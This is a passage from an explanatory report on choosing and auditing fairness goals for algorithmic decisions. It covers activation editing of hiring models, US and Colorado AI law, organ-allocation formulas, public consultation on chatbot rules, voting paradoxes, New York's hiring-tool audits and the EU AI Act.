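These experiments were limited because the prompts usually lacked detailed job descriptions and the researchers compared only Black with white and male with female. They cite a larger study by An and colleagues that included job descriptions and found gaps of just 1–2%. In real use, recruiters also read the output and may ignore it. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) warns that a model's biases can grow when organisations build it into a decision system, partly because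 people differ in how sceptical they are of its output. The sizes of the gaps will have changed with newer models, but buyers should worry that passing a test was such a poor guide to how the same model behaved with a slightly longer prompt.

### Editing the model instead of the instruction

Karvonen and Marks had more success with a method that uses no words. As a language model reads a CV, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged these for texts about Black people and texts about white people, and took the difference between the averages as a direction *u* that tracks race. They then changed each list *v* to

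*v′* = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*) × *u*

where *v*·*u* is how far the list lies along that direction and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. If texts about one group average 4 on this scale and texts about the other average 2, the edit sets every CV to 3. The researchers did the same for sex.

In the four open-weight models, this reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. Two of the models lost less than half a point on a standard exam of general ability, but one lost 3.7 points. The directions came from artificial examples and still worked on real CVs, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on one particular prompt.

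A city that rents a model from a developer cannot edit the model's activations itself, because it has no access to them. The method also removes information that a fair decision sometimes needs. For example, the shop in Wang and colleagues' test has to know that a hijab is religious dress. A council that edited out disability in the same way would make its model worse at deciding who needs home care. An engineer has to choose which traits to neutralise for which decisions, which is again a choice about what equality means.

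### When the buyer writes the principle

Governments can also put instructions about fairness into their contracts. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which cited image failures like Gemini's and set two principles for the language models that American agencies buy. Models must be "truth-seeking", which includes being historically accurate and acknowledging uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral and not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

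In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into contracts, collect documentation such as model cards from vendors, and give users a way to report bad output. Agencies had until March 2026 to revise their purchasing rules. The order lets vendors show neutrality by disclosing system prompts, specifications and evaluations, and discourages agencies from demanding the model's weights.

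There is a reasonable case for an order of this kind. A government is entitled to specify what it buys, and officials who use a model to summarise history or law need accurate answers. Because the rule covers only government purchases, companies can still sell other models to everyone else. Disclosure also gives agencies something to check.

One objection to the purchasing rule is that its definition of neutrality is not neutral, because it describes one side's ideas as dogma. Vendors who want to keep their contracts also have reason to avoid whatever the current administration dislikes, which could make models less accurate. For example, whether Black people are underrepresented among management analysts is a factual question, but a developer worried about appearing to favour DEI might train a model to avoid it. The rule could also affect private users, since developers may prefer to sell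 one model to all their customers.

The order's two principles can also conflict, as fairness measures can. A model that gave equal space to two parties' claims about voter fraud would look neutral but could still mislead people about the evidence. Agencies that want to enforce neutrality will need tests, and vendors will train their models to pass them. The disclosure requirements seem the most useful part of the order, because people who disagree about neutrality can still use the documents.

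### What words add and what they hide

An instruction in words fixes one weakness of formulas by leaving room for exceptions. A two-point limit applies to every case, but a capable model can allow for a late payslip that explains a discrepancy, or avoid showing a range of people in a picture of a medieval pope. It would be hard to list all such exceptions in advance.

But many equality goals are about totals, and an instruction about a single case cannot control a total. In the invented city, the predictor checked 15% of older claimants and 25% of younger ones. A language model that is given one file at a time has neither figure. Even if it treats identical files the same way, it will check younger people more often whenever their files look more suspicious. To equalise the burden, the city would have to give the model the whole list and a running count, or use ordinary code to adjust its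 choices. The code would need a number for how much inequality to allow, so the council would again have to choose a fairness measure.

Anyone can read the constitution or the Model Spec, but the weight given to fairness against other goals is in the reward model, which outsiders don't see. If the goal were a formula, a councillor could work out that weight. The developer can also change the weight by retraining the model, without altering the principles or the city's instruction. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* observes that the constitution does not name who must approve changes to it.

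Outsiders can still learn a lot by experiment. A city can run its own files through the model twice, changing only the name, without waiting to find out which claims were wrong. To detect a net gap *d* with the same error rates as in the Smart Check example, it needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × *f* / *d*²

files, where *f* is the share of files on which the decision changes. If 4% of decisions change in one group's favour and 2% in the other's, *f* is 6% and *d* is two points, so about 1,200 files are enough. That is far fewer than the 6,400 real applicants Amsterdam would have needed to detect a gap of similar size. The test only shows whether the name matters, however, and cannot reveal whether the model wrongly flags one group more often for other reasons.

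Anthropic writes that clear rules make the most sense when errors are so serious that predictability and ease of evaluation become critical. Benefit checks and hiring fit that description. A cautious city would use a language model to read letters and extract facts, and leave the choice of whom to investigate to an explicit rule. If the city lets the model choose, it should log the full prompt with every decision and repeat the name test whenever the prompt or the model changes, even if the only change is an added paragraph about the department's values.

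## Who chooses the goal, and by what procedure

If a city uses an explicit rule to decide whom to investigate, somebody still has to write the rule. In the invented city, an official wrote it. Amsterdam's officials picked the false positive share, and Meta and the Justice Department negotiated the targets for housing adverts. The people affected had little say in any of these choices.

Those who could choose the goal differ in their right to decide for other people, in what they know, and in how easily those people can remove them.

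| Chooser | Right to decide for others | Knowledge | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Strong, because voters elect it | Good on what voters want, thin on data and models | Voters, at the next election |
| Agency | Borrowed from a statute | Good on cases and records | Ministers or legislators |
| Court | Limited to disputes under existing law | Whatever the two sides put in evidence | Very hard in most countries |
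| Company | Over its own product | Best on the model, often poor on the people it scores | Customers can leave, but a rejected applicant is not the customer |
| People affected | A claim to be heard, but no mandate to bind everyone else | Best on what an error does to somebody | Depends on who picked them |

Agencies usually choose the goal, because they hold the files and the software can't run until someone specifies a number. But if the statute's only guidance is the word "equally", the agency decides a question that the legislators never discussed. The people affected have relevant knowledge but no authority to choose. Amsterdam's advisory council of benefit recipients knew a lot about needless investigations, but the city went ahead against its advice.

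A legislature has the best claim to choose the goal, but it may be unable to make that choice last. The Colorado legislature's choice lasted two years and never took effect.

### Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first American law of its kind on AI in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and similar matters. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) defined "algorithmic discrimination" as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavours people because of traits such as age. It required developers, and the businesses that used their systems, to take reasonable care to protect people from such discrimination. The businesses also had to run risk-management programmes and assess the systems' impact. The legislature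 set the goal but did not choose a fairness measure, and it left the attorney general to write detailed rules.

Governor Jared Polis signed the law with "reservations". Within weeks he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, said they wanted to revise it. In a special session in August 2025, lawmakers seemed to have a deal on a Sunday night, but it had collapsed by Monday. They instead postponed the law's start date from February to 30 June 2026 (The Colorado Sun, 2025). Representative Brianna Titone took her name off the bill and said big technology companies wanted no liability of any kind.

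On 9 April 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued to block the law, and on 24 April the federal Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Three days later a magistrate judge approved a pause in enforcement that both sides had agreed to. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, Weiser cannot enforce the law or any replacement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which it had not yet filed.

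A replacement was already in draft. According to Woodruff (2026), in *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*, Polis had convened a working group on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, and its meetings were not fully public. Legislators introduced a bill nearly identical to the draft on 1 May, and a committee approved it unanimously on 5 May. Polis signed it on 14 May (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law, due to take effect in January 2027, mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions and explain bad outcomes. It drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026).

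Rodriguez also sponsored the replacement, though he complained that it was "whittled down to no testing, no requirements". He blamed the money that technology companies had spent and the Trump administration's different direction on AI. His explanation is plausible but incomplete. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) shows that the state's American Civil Liberties Union and a disability coalition testified for the bill alongside the Colorado Technology Association, while Consumer Reports and others asked for amendments. Some supporters may have concluded that they would not get anything better.

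The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that Weiser's department adopted rules for the new law on 19 November 2026. That gives xAI 28 days to seek its injunction, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). No court has decided whether the 2024 duty was constitutional.

### Whether anyone should have to look

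xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the duty compelled speech, because the company would have had to alter Grok's answers to fit the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. Its best evidence is in the definition of discrimination, which exempted uses meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Colorado had in effect sided with anti-subordination against anti-classification. xAI also complains that the key terms were vague, and that the official who would define them was the one who would enforce them.

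The Justice Department (2026) objects that the law made companies responsible for unintentional disparities. The department predicts that companies facing liability will adjust their systems by race and sex until the disparities disappear, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

The department has a point, since reweighting and separate thresholds both use people's group membership. But some remedies don't, such as retraining the hospital algorithm to predict illness instead of costs. The Colorado law also covered only "unlawful" effects and required reasonable care, not equal rates. xAI's argument about speech suits an essay on history better than a mortgage score. But one product can produce both kinds of output, and xAI itself mentions that recruiters can use Grok to screen CVs.

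The argument for the duty is that a disparity shows up only across many decisions, while each rejected applicant sees only one. The hospital algorithm is a good test of the protections that remain without the duty. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) provides a right to correct wrong data, but this would have changed nothing because the algorithm's records of patients' spending were accurate. The law also offers human review in some cases, but that probably would not have helped much either, since the hospital's doctors had corrected little of the bias. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but using it requires evidence of a pattern, and the company holds the data. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* also finds it unclear how well disclosure rules can prevent discrimination that nobody sees.

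A legislature could require companies to report results by group without requiring them to close every gap they report. Courts would decide which gaps broke the law. This would answer only part of the Justice Department's objection, because a company that has to publish a gap will feel pressure to close it.

### How patients changed the kidney formula

About 100,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney. When a dead donor has not named a recipient, software ranks the candidates by a published formula, which the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network sets under federal supervision. Between 2004 and 2014, patients, surgeons, data scientists and officials argued over a new formula. The scholar David Robinson describes the process in a book from the Russell Sage Foundation, and he goes through the main events in a discussion that Hendrix (2023) published in *Voices in the Code*.

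The first proposal was to maximise the years of life gained from the available kidneys. In February 2007 planners presented it to hundreds of people in Dallas, with graphs showing who would gain and lose. The share of kidneys going to people in their 20s would rise from 7% to 23%, and the share going to people in their 50s would fall by about half. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, told the meeting that this would punish him for looking after himself. He would have had a much better chance of getting a kidney if his own had failed earlier. Many other patients and advocates objected, and the network dropped the plan.

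The second proposal left each person's chance of a transplant roughly unchanged but gave the youngest and healthiest kidneys to the youngest and healthiest patients. This raised problems under the Age Discrimination Act. The third proposal, a compromise, offers the best fifth of kidneys first to the fifth of candidates with the longest expected survival. The network estimated that its plan would add 8,380 years of life annually (Eidelson 2013). Supporters of an earlier draft had expected that draft to add 15,223. If the two estimates are comparable, the compromise gave up about 6,800 years of life annually for the sake of older patients' chances.

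A less famous change did more for racial equality. Waiting time used to begin when a doctor put a patient on the list, which favoured patients with good access to doctors, and those patients were more often white. Under the formula that took effect on 4 December 2014 (the date given by Data & Society), waiting time begins when the patient needs dialysis. Transplant rates for listed patients of different races then converged, although the network changed other rules at the same time.

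Robinson thinks the process worked as well as it did because somebody paid for graphs, plain-language summaries and annual reports, and because a separate body did the analysis. He had expected public input to work like a measure of existing opinions, but found that people changed each other's minds. But he says the network did little to help people without money or time to take part. The debate concentrated on the balance between total benefit and equal chances, which anyone could alter by changing a parameter. It hardly touched the geographical zones that made a patient's chances many times better in some states than in others, and it did not deal with how patients get onto the list.

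The network's board kept the final say within the process, but a court later settled other important questions in a few days. Congress also has power over the network, and in 2023 it let the government replace the contractor that had run the network since 1986.

### A mistake in the lung weights

Lung allocation shows how a public formula can expose a value judgement and then let people correct one. From 2005 to 2023 each candidate had a score from 0 to 100. Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, give it as

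score = 100 × (*T* − 2 × *W* + 730) / 1,095

where *T* is the number of days the patient should live in the year after a transplant, and *W* the number in the next year without one.

Suppose one patient is expected to live 60 days without a transplant and 230 with one, and another 150 days without and 350 with. The second would gain more days, 200 against 170, but the first gets the lungs because they score 76.7 and the second scores 71.2. This happens because the 2 in the formula gives extra weight to urgency. If it were a 1, the second patient would come first. People who think the network favours the sickest patients too much or too little can therefore argue for changing that number.

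Other parts of the policy were harder to read because they implied weights that nobody had written down. Before 2023, the network sorted candidates into ordered classes by distance, blood type and other factors, and used the score only within each class. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) estimated the weights implied by this ordering from records of past matches. In 2017, the network replaced its local zones with circles around the donor's hospital in response to a lawsuit in New York, not on its own initiative.

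In 2023 the network moved to a single composite score, which adds up points for urgency, expected survival, difficulty of matching, distance and other factors. The first weights hurt candidates with blood type O, who can receive lungs only from type O donors, even though type O lungs are compatible with everyone. As *Identical versus compatible blood typing* explains, candidates with the donor's own blood type used to come first. This had protected type O candidates, but under the new score they had to compete with everyone else for type O lungs and got too few points to make up for it. Analyses by the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation revealed the problem, and the network adjusted the weights later that year.

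The fault in Smart Check's threshold was about as simple as the one in the lung score, and Amsterdam cancelled the project. The lung score had an owner with authority to revise it, outside specialists with data, and a specific weight that they could identify as the problem. Even so, the specialists found the fault only after patients had lost priority. According to Shin and colleagues, the official simulator dated from 2015, and its makers released it as a black box, so outsiders could not easily test new weights in advance.

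### Training a redistribution rule on votes

The transplant network consulted people and then wrote a formula. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind tried to avoid writing the formula themselves by having a computer learn a rule for sharing money from the way people voted.

Online volunteers played in groups of four. In each round one player got 10 coins and the others often got fewer, and everyone decided how much to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players. If the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins and three poor players with 2 coins each put in everything, the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The researchers considered three rules that people had designed.

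| Rule | Returned to rich player | Returned to each poor player | Final holdings, rich and poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 and 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 and 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 and 5.0 |

Players tried two rules and voted for the one to use in a final round. The researchers trained simulated players to imitate how people contributed and voted, then trained a neural network to find the rule that won the most votes from them. The network's rule resembled the last one in the table, except that it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. When new human players voted, a majority chose it over each of the three alternatives.

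This is an impressive way to discover a compromise, since nobody had proposed that exact rule, but it leaves most of the choice of goal with the researchers. They decided who could vote, that a simple majority would win, and that the poor players would usually outnumber the rich one. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a tyranny of the majority and do not propose that AI should govern. Their players could also see all the money in the game they were voting on, whereas a claimant voting on a benefits model would have to guess what it does to other people.

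### Asking the public about chatbots

AI companies have consulted the public on a larger scale. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a "public constitution", then trained one model on it and another on the company's own constitution. The two documents overlapped by about half, but the public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias than the other on a standard test covering nine kinds of social group, and did about as well on language and mathematics.

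The procedure kept only statements that appealed to both of the main opinion groups it identified. It dropped one statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but it leaves out the disagreements that anyone setting an equality goal has to settle. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

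OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to experiment with democratic procedures. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge answers to contested requests, and compared their judgements with its Model Spec. The participants mostly agreed with the document, and where they did not, OpenAI adopted some changes and rejected others. In both companies' exercises, the public could make suggestions, but the company decided what to do with them.

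### Who belongs in the sample

A sample that represents the whole population can still be the wrong group to ask, because the people a system makes decisions about may see it differently. Mengchen Dong, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about AI that would decide welfare claims faster but make more mistakes. Most people would accept a small loss of accuracy for faster decisions, but welfare claimants were consistently less willing to accept AI in the system.

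Suppose claimants would tolerate one extra wrong decision per 100 and everyone else would tolerate six. If a tenth of the sample are claimants, the average is 5.5, and the city will set its system close to what non-claimants want. A larger sample with the same share of claimants would not help, because the average would stay about the same.

Asking everyone to imagine being a claimant doesn't solve the problem either. Non-claimants overestimated how far claimants would trade accuracy for speed, even when the researchers paid them for correct guesses. The city therefore needs to survey enough claimants that it can report their answers separately. It still has to decide how much weight to give those answers, because claimants bear the errors but taxpayers, who fund the system, also have a legitimate interest in it.

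### What votes cannot settle

Even if the right people take part in the decision, they may have no collective preference. Suppose three equal blocs on the city council each rank three ways of filling the electricians' course.

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | Highest scores | Best 50 from each side | Lottery among low scorers |
| Bloc 2 | Best 50 from each side | Lottery among low scorers | Highest scores |
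| Bloc 3 | Lottery among low scorers | Highest scores | Best 50 from each side |

Two of the three blocs prefer the highest scores to the even split, two prefer the even split to the lottery, and two prefer the lottery to the highest scores. Whichever list the council adopts, a majority would prefer another. If it votes on two lists and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

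The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least three options, no voting rule can meet a few basic conditions unless it makes one person a dictator. The rule must turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options based only on how people rank those two.

The result is less discouraging when people disagree along a single scale. In the earlier example of three benefits models, the gaps between age groups were 5, 2 and 0 points. If every councillor has a favourite gap and prefers models closer to it, the middle councillor's favourite wins a majority vote against each alternative. So a vote on one trade-off, such as how many overpayments to give up for a smaller gap, is likely to produce a stable answer.

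A series of such votes can still add up to nonsense. Three councillors might vote as follows.

| | Gap of at most 2 points | At least 1,290 overpayments found | At most 2,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Councillor 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Councillor 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each councillor holds a coherent view, but none of the city's three models can meet all three of the majority's demands, so an engineer will have to drop one. The council should vote on whole packages that engineers have shown to be feasible, as the kidney planners did with their graphs.

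Developers of language models use a voting rule too, often without choosing to. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved in 2023 that when raters differ in ways that the reward model's inputs don't capture, ordinary training on their comparisons amounts to a Borda count, in which an option earns points for each option ranked below it on each ballot. Under a Borda count, adding or removing a third answer can change which of two others scores higher. The answers a company chooses to show raters can therefore affect which view of fairness the model learns.

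### Reasons and authority

If counting preferences cannot settle which goal to adopt, the chooser has to give reasons. Reuben Binns argued in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018) that organisations should justify their systems by principles that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or moral theory. This rules out some goals. A city could not defend extra checks on young people by saying that the young are lazy. But it could defend either equal false positive rates or equal numbers of checks, so it would still need another way to choose between them.

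Gabriel made a similar argument about AI in general in 2020, saying that since people will go on disagreeing about morality, developers should look for principles that are fair to people who disagree. One thing he suggested was Rawls's veil of ignorance, where people choose principles without knowing their own position. Laura Weidinger and colleagues, including Gabriel, tried this with 2,508 participants in 2023. People who did not know their place in a group were more likely to want an AI assistant to help the worst-off member, and more likely to stand by their choice once they learned their place. A council could use this method for new questions, but it is less useful for welfare checks because claimants already know their own position.

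In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar distinguishes what power is used for, how it is used, and who has the right to use it. A company can pursue a good goal by a careful procedure and still have no right to impose it. On this view, surveys of 1,000 people improve how Anthropic and OpenAI choose their principles, but they don't give either company authority over anyone. That matters little while customers can pick another chatbot, but it matters a great deal if an agency uses the same model to screen benefit claims, because claimants can't go elsewhere. The agency should then have to adopt the goal as its own, through whatever procedure the law gives it.

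Lazar also argues that those who hold such power owe an explanation to the community as a whole, because citizens together have to judge whether its use is legitimate. Under Colorado's replacement law, individuals who have had a bad outcome receive explanations. The 2024 law's published statements and reports to the attorney general would have come closer to the community-wide explanation Lazar argues for.

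## Auditing whether the system pursues the goal

In the statements and reports that Colorado dropped, companies would have described their own systems to the public. Someone else would still have had to check those descriptions. An auditor does this as an outsider, by examining whether a system meets a stated standard.

Suppose the invented city hires an auditor for its housing-benefit model. She needs the council's resolution and the official's two-point limit as the standard to apply. She also needs the model's objective, because the limit alone doesn't show how the system trades overpayments against equality. She needs the decisions, with each claimant's age and any other relevant trait, and the outcomes of the cases, including a random sample of those the system did not flag. Finally, she needs enough independence to publish an unwelcome answer, which means direct access to the records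 and a fee that doesn't depend on her findings. An audited body can influence what an auditor sees. Guidehouse, for example, had to review Meta's advert system using totals that Meta supplied.

Few auditors get all of this. New York City's law on hiring software is the best-studied attempt to make audits compulsory, and it requires only data on decisions broken down by group and some independence for the auditor.

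### New York's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that employers use to choose people for jobs and promotions. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first to require bias audits of commercial systems. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool ten business days before using it. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a company that uses or develops the tool cannot carry out the audit.

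Auditors compare applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that picks candidates, they calculate

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 42 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.42 / 0.50, or 0.84. The four-fifths rule sets the threshold at 0.8, so this tool would pass, but it would fail if it advanced only 39 women.

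The city's law contains no such line. Employers don't have to act on an audit's results, according to city guidance cited in National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. A company whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 could post the figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

The ratio also depends only on who applied and who advanced. Suppose 40 of the men and 40 of the women could do the job well, and compare three tools.

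| | Men advanced | Suitable men advanced | Women advanced | Suitable women advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate for everyone | 50 | 36 | 42 | 34 | 0.84 |
| Random | 50 | 20 | 42 | 17 | 0.84 |
| Accurate for men only | 50 | 36 | 42 | 10 | 0.84 |

The last tool rejects three-quarters of the suitable women, but its audit would look the same as the other tools' audits. Employers never learn how rejected applicants would have performed. They do know how the people they hired performed, but the law doesn't require them to compare this with the tool's scores.

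Some tools give scores instead of picking people. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and those are 16 men and 4 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

### What researchers found in the published audits

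For the paper *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These employers tend to hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ among other employers.

According to the study, nobody can tell from a missing audit whether an employer broke the law, because the law may not apply to the way that employer uses its software. The study calls this situation "null compliance". The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its own procedures. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said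 that the law didn't apply to them.

The results that employers published were reassuring, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, but they may well be a favourable selection. Auditors told the researchers' colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a poor result, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help somebody sue.

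A larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (2025), found less favourable results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, and 53% of them had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Most individual ratios could still be high, because each audit reports many. If an audit has 14 ratios and each independently has a 5% chance of being below 0.8, the chance of at least one low ratio is 51%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from sex alone.

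Missing data makes even these figures doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the calculations left those people out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and *x* more applicants belong to no known group, the group's true selection rate is somewhere between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

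In the example above, suppose that another 60 people applied without stating their sex. If all of them were women, the selection rate for women could be anything from 42/160 to 102/160, or 26% to 64%, depending on how many of the 60 were selected. Compared with the men's 50%, that gives an impact ratio between about 0.5 and 1.3. By this method, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8. That figure assumes the extreme case, in which all unknown applicants belong to the same group. When the researchers assumed instead that unknown applicants resembled the known ones, it fell to 28%.

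Auditors may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, which often excludes Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. They may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so the audit a company posts on its website may contain little or no data from that company. They may use test data when real data is scarce. In some audits, the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator, so those audits didn't measure how the tool treats real people.

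Gerchick and colleagues recommend that the city collect all the audits in one public place and make employers keep old audits online. This would be cheap and would have saved the researchers hundreds of hours of searching. More than half of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, which is impossible by definition. This happened because auditors disagreed about which group to compare the others with, and a standard form would probably fix that.

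### One problem or seventeen

New York State's Comptroller, its chief auditor, examined how well the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025 as report 2024-N-6. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's consumer department reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. Timko and Schmidt's firm carries out such audits.

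All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published something, so neither count covers employers that published nothing. The more serious violations are likely to be among those employers.

The city had relied mainly on complaints and received very few. State auditors tested the city's helpline, and 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached the department. Staff told one caller to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

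The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It said there was no evidence of widespread violations and that it had limited resources. It would not research why complaints were so rare, set up a process to look for violations without waiting for complaints, or fully investigate the problems the state had found.

The department now has more resources. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that in September 2026 its new commissioner, Sam Levine, announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. A settlement with the delivery company DoorDash that month requires a system that lets workers send trip details straight to the department. A similar system for job applicants would give auditors evidence that had not passed through the employer. New York City Council's *Local Law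 No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

Other states have been slow to adopt similar audits. Connecticut drew on New York's law for its own, which takes effect in October 2027, but requires notices instead of bias audits. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) adds that Connecticut's courts may consider an employer's testing for bias when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test, though not necessarily to publish the results.

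### Adjusting software that nobody may open

Employers usually rent their hiring software, so they and their auditors often can't see how it works. Public bodies have the same problem. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies a public college in Ontario that uses software to predict which new students will complete their programmes. Advisers contact the students who are predicted to drop out. The vendor's platform selects the algorithm and staff cannot change it, so if it treats groups unequally, they can do little except adjust its predictions afterwards.

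The researchers had the college's records for 168,550 first-semester students but not the model in use, so they built a replica of the same general type and treated it as a black box. They tried six published methods of adjusting predictions to make them fairer and tested the results on 42,138 students whose records they had set aside. For each method, they checked the fairness measures and which students would drop off the advisers' lists.

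One method aimed to recognise successful students equally well among women and men.

| | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who completed, correctly predicted | 96.6% | 99.8% | 93.1% | 99.5% |
| Students who did not complete, missed | 56.1% | 83.7% | 40.6% | 73.4% |
| All students flagged for help | 12.2% | 3.7% | 23.0% | 8.6% |

The gap in the top row fell from 3.5 points to 0.3, which would look like an improvement on a dashboard. But the method narrowed the gap by predicting success for almost everyone, so far more struggling students would get no call from an adviser. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", meaning that the measures converge while the errors that affect people stay the same or get worse. They don't suggest that anyone intends to deceive.

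New York's impact ratio wouldn't help much here. If "selected" means predicted to succeed, the adjustment raises the ratio for men from 0.88 to 0.95. If "selected" means flagged for help, the same adjustment lowers the ratio for women from 0.53 to 0.43. An auditor would have to know how being flagged affects a student before she could say whether the system had become more equal.

Another method made the software predict success for about half of every group. This made the groups nearly equal, but half of the students would need an adviser. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term.

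Two more methods adjusted predictions in the wrong direction. The researchers had set up both to treat the smallest group as disadvantaged and give it more predictions of success. International students were the smaller group, but the software already predicted success for 91.6% of them, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. One method changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and the share of struggling international students whom the software missed rose from 56.3% to 77.3%.

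The study covers only one college and a replica, and McConvey and colleagues don't expect the exact percentages to apply elsewhere. Their own adaptations also partly caused the misdirected corrections. When they defined the disadvantaged group as the one with the lowest predicted success, one of the two methods nearly halved the gap between domestic and international students, but missed more struggling domestic students. The other method changed nothing. The result for women and men is more worrying for auditors, because anyone who checked only the measure the method was built to improve would have approved it.

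### Assessments under the EU's AI Act

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of "high-risk" system, a category that includes software for hiring and for decisions on public benefits. Companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance must do the same. An ordinary private employer does not have to make this assessment, even if its hiring software counts as high-risk.

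The assessment must describe how and how often the organisation will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, and what harm they could suffer. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The organisation reports the results to the national authority that supervises the market. Public bodies must generally also enter a summary in an EU database.

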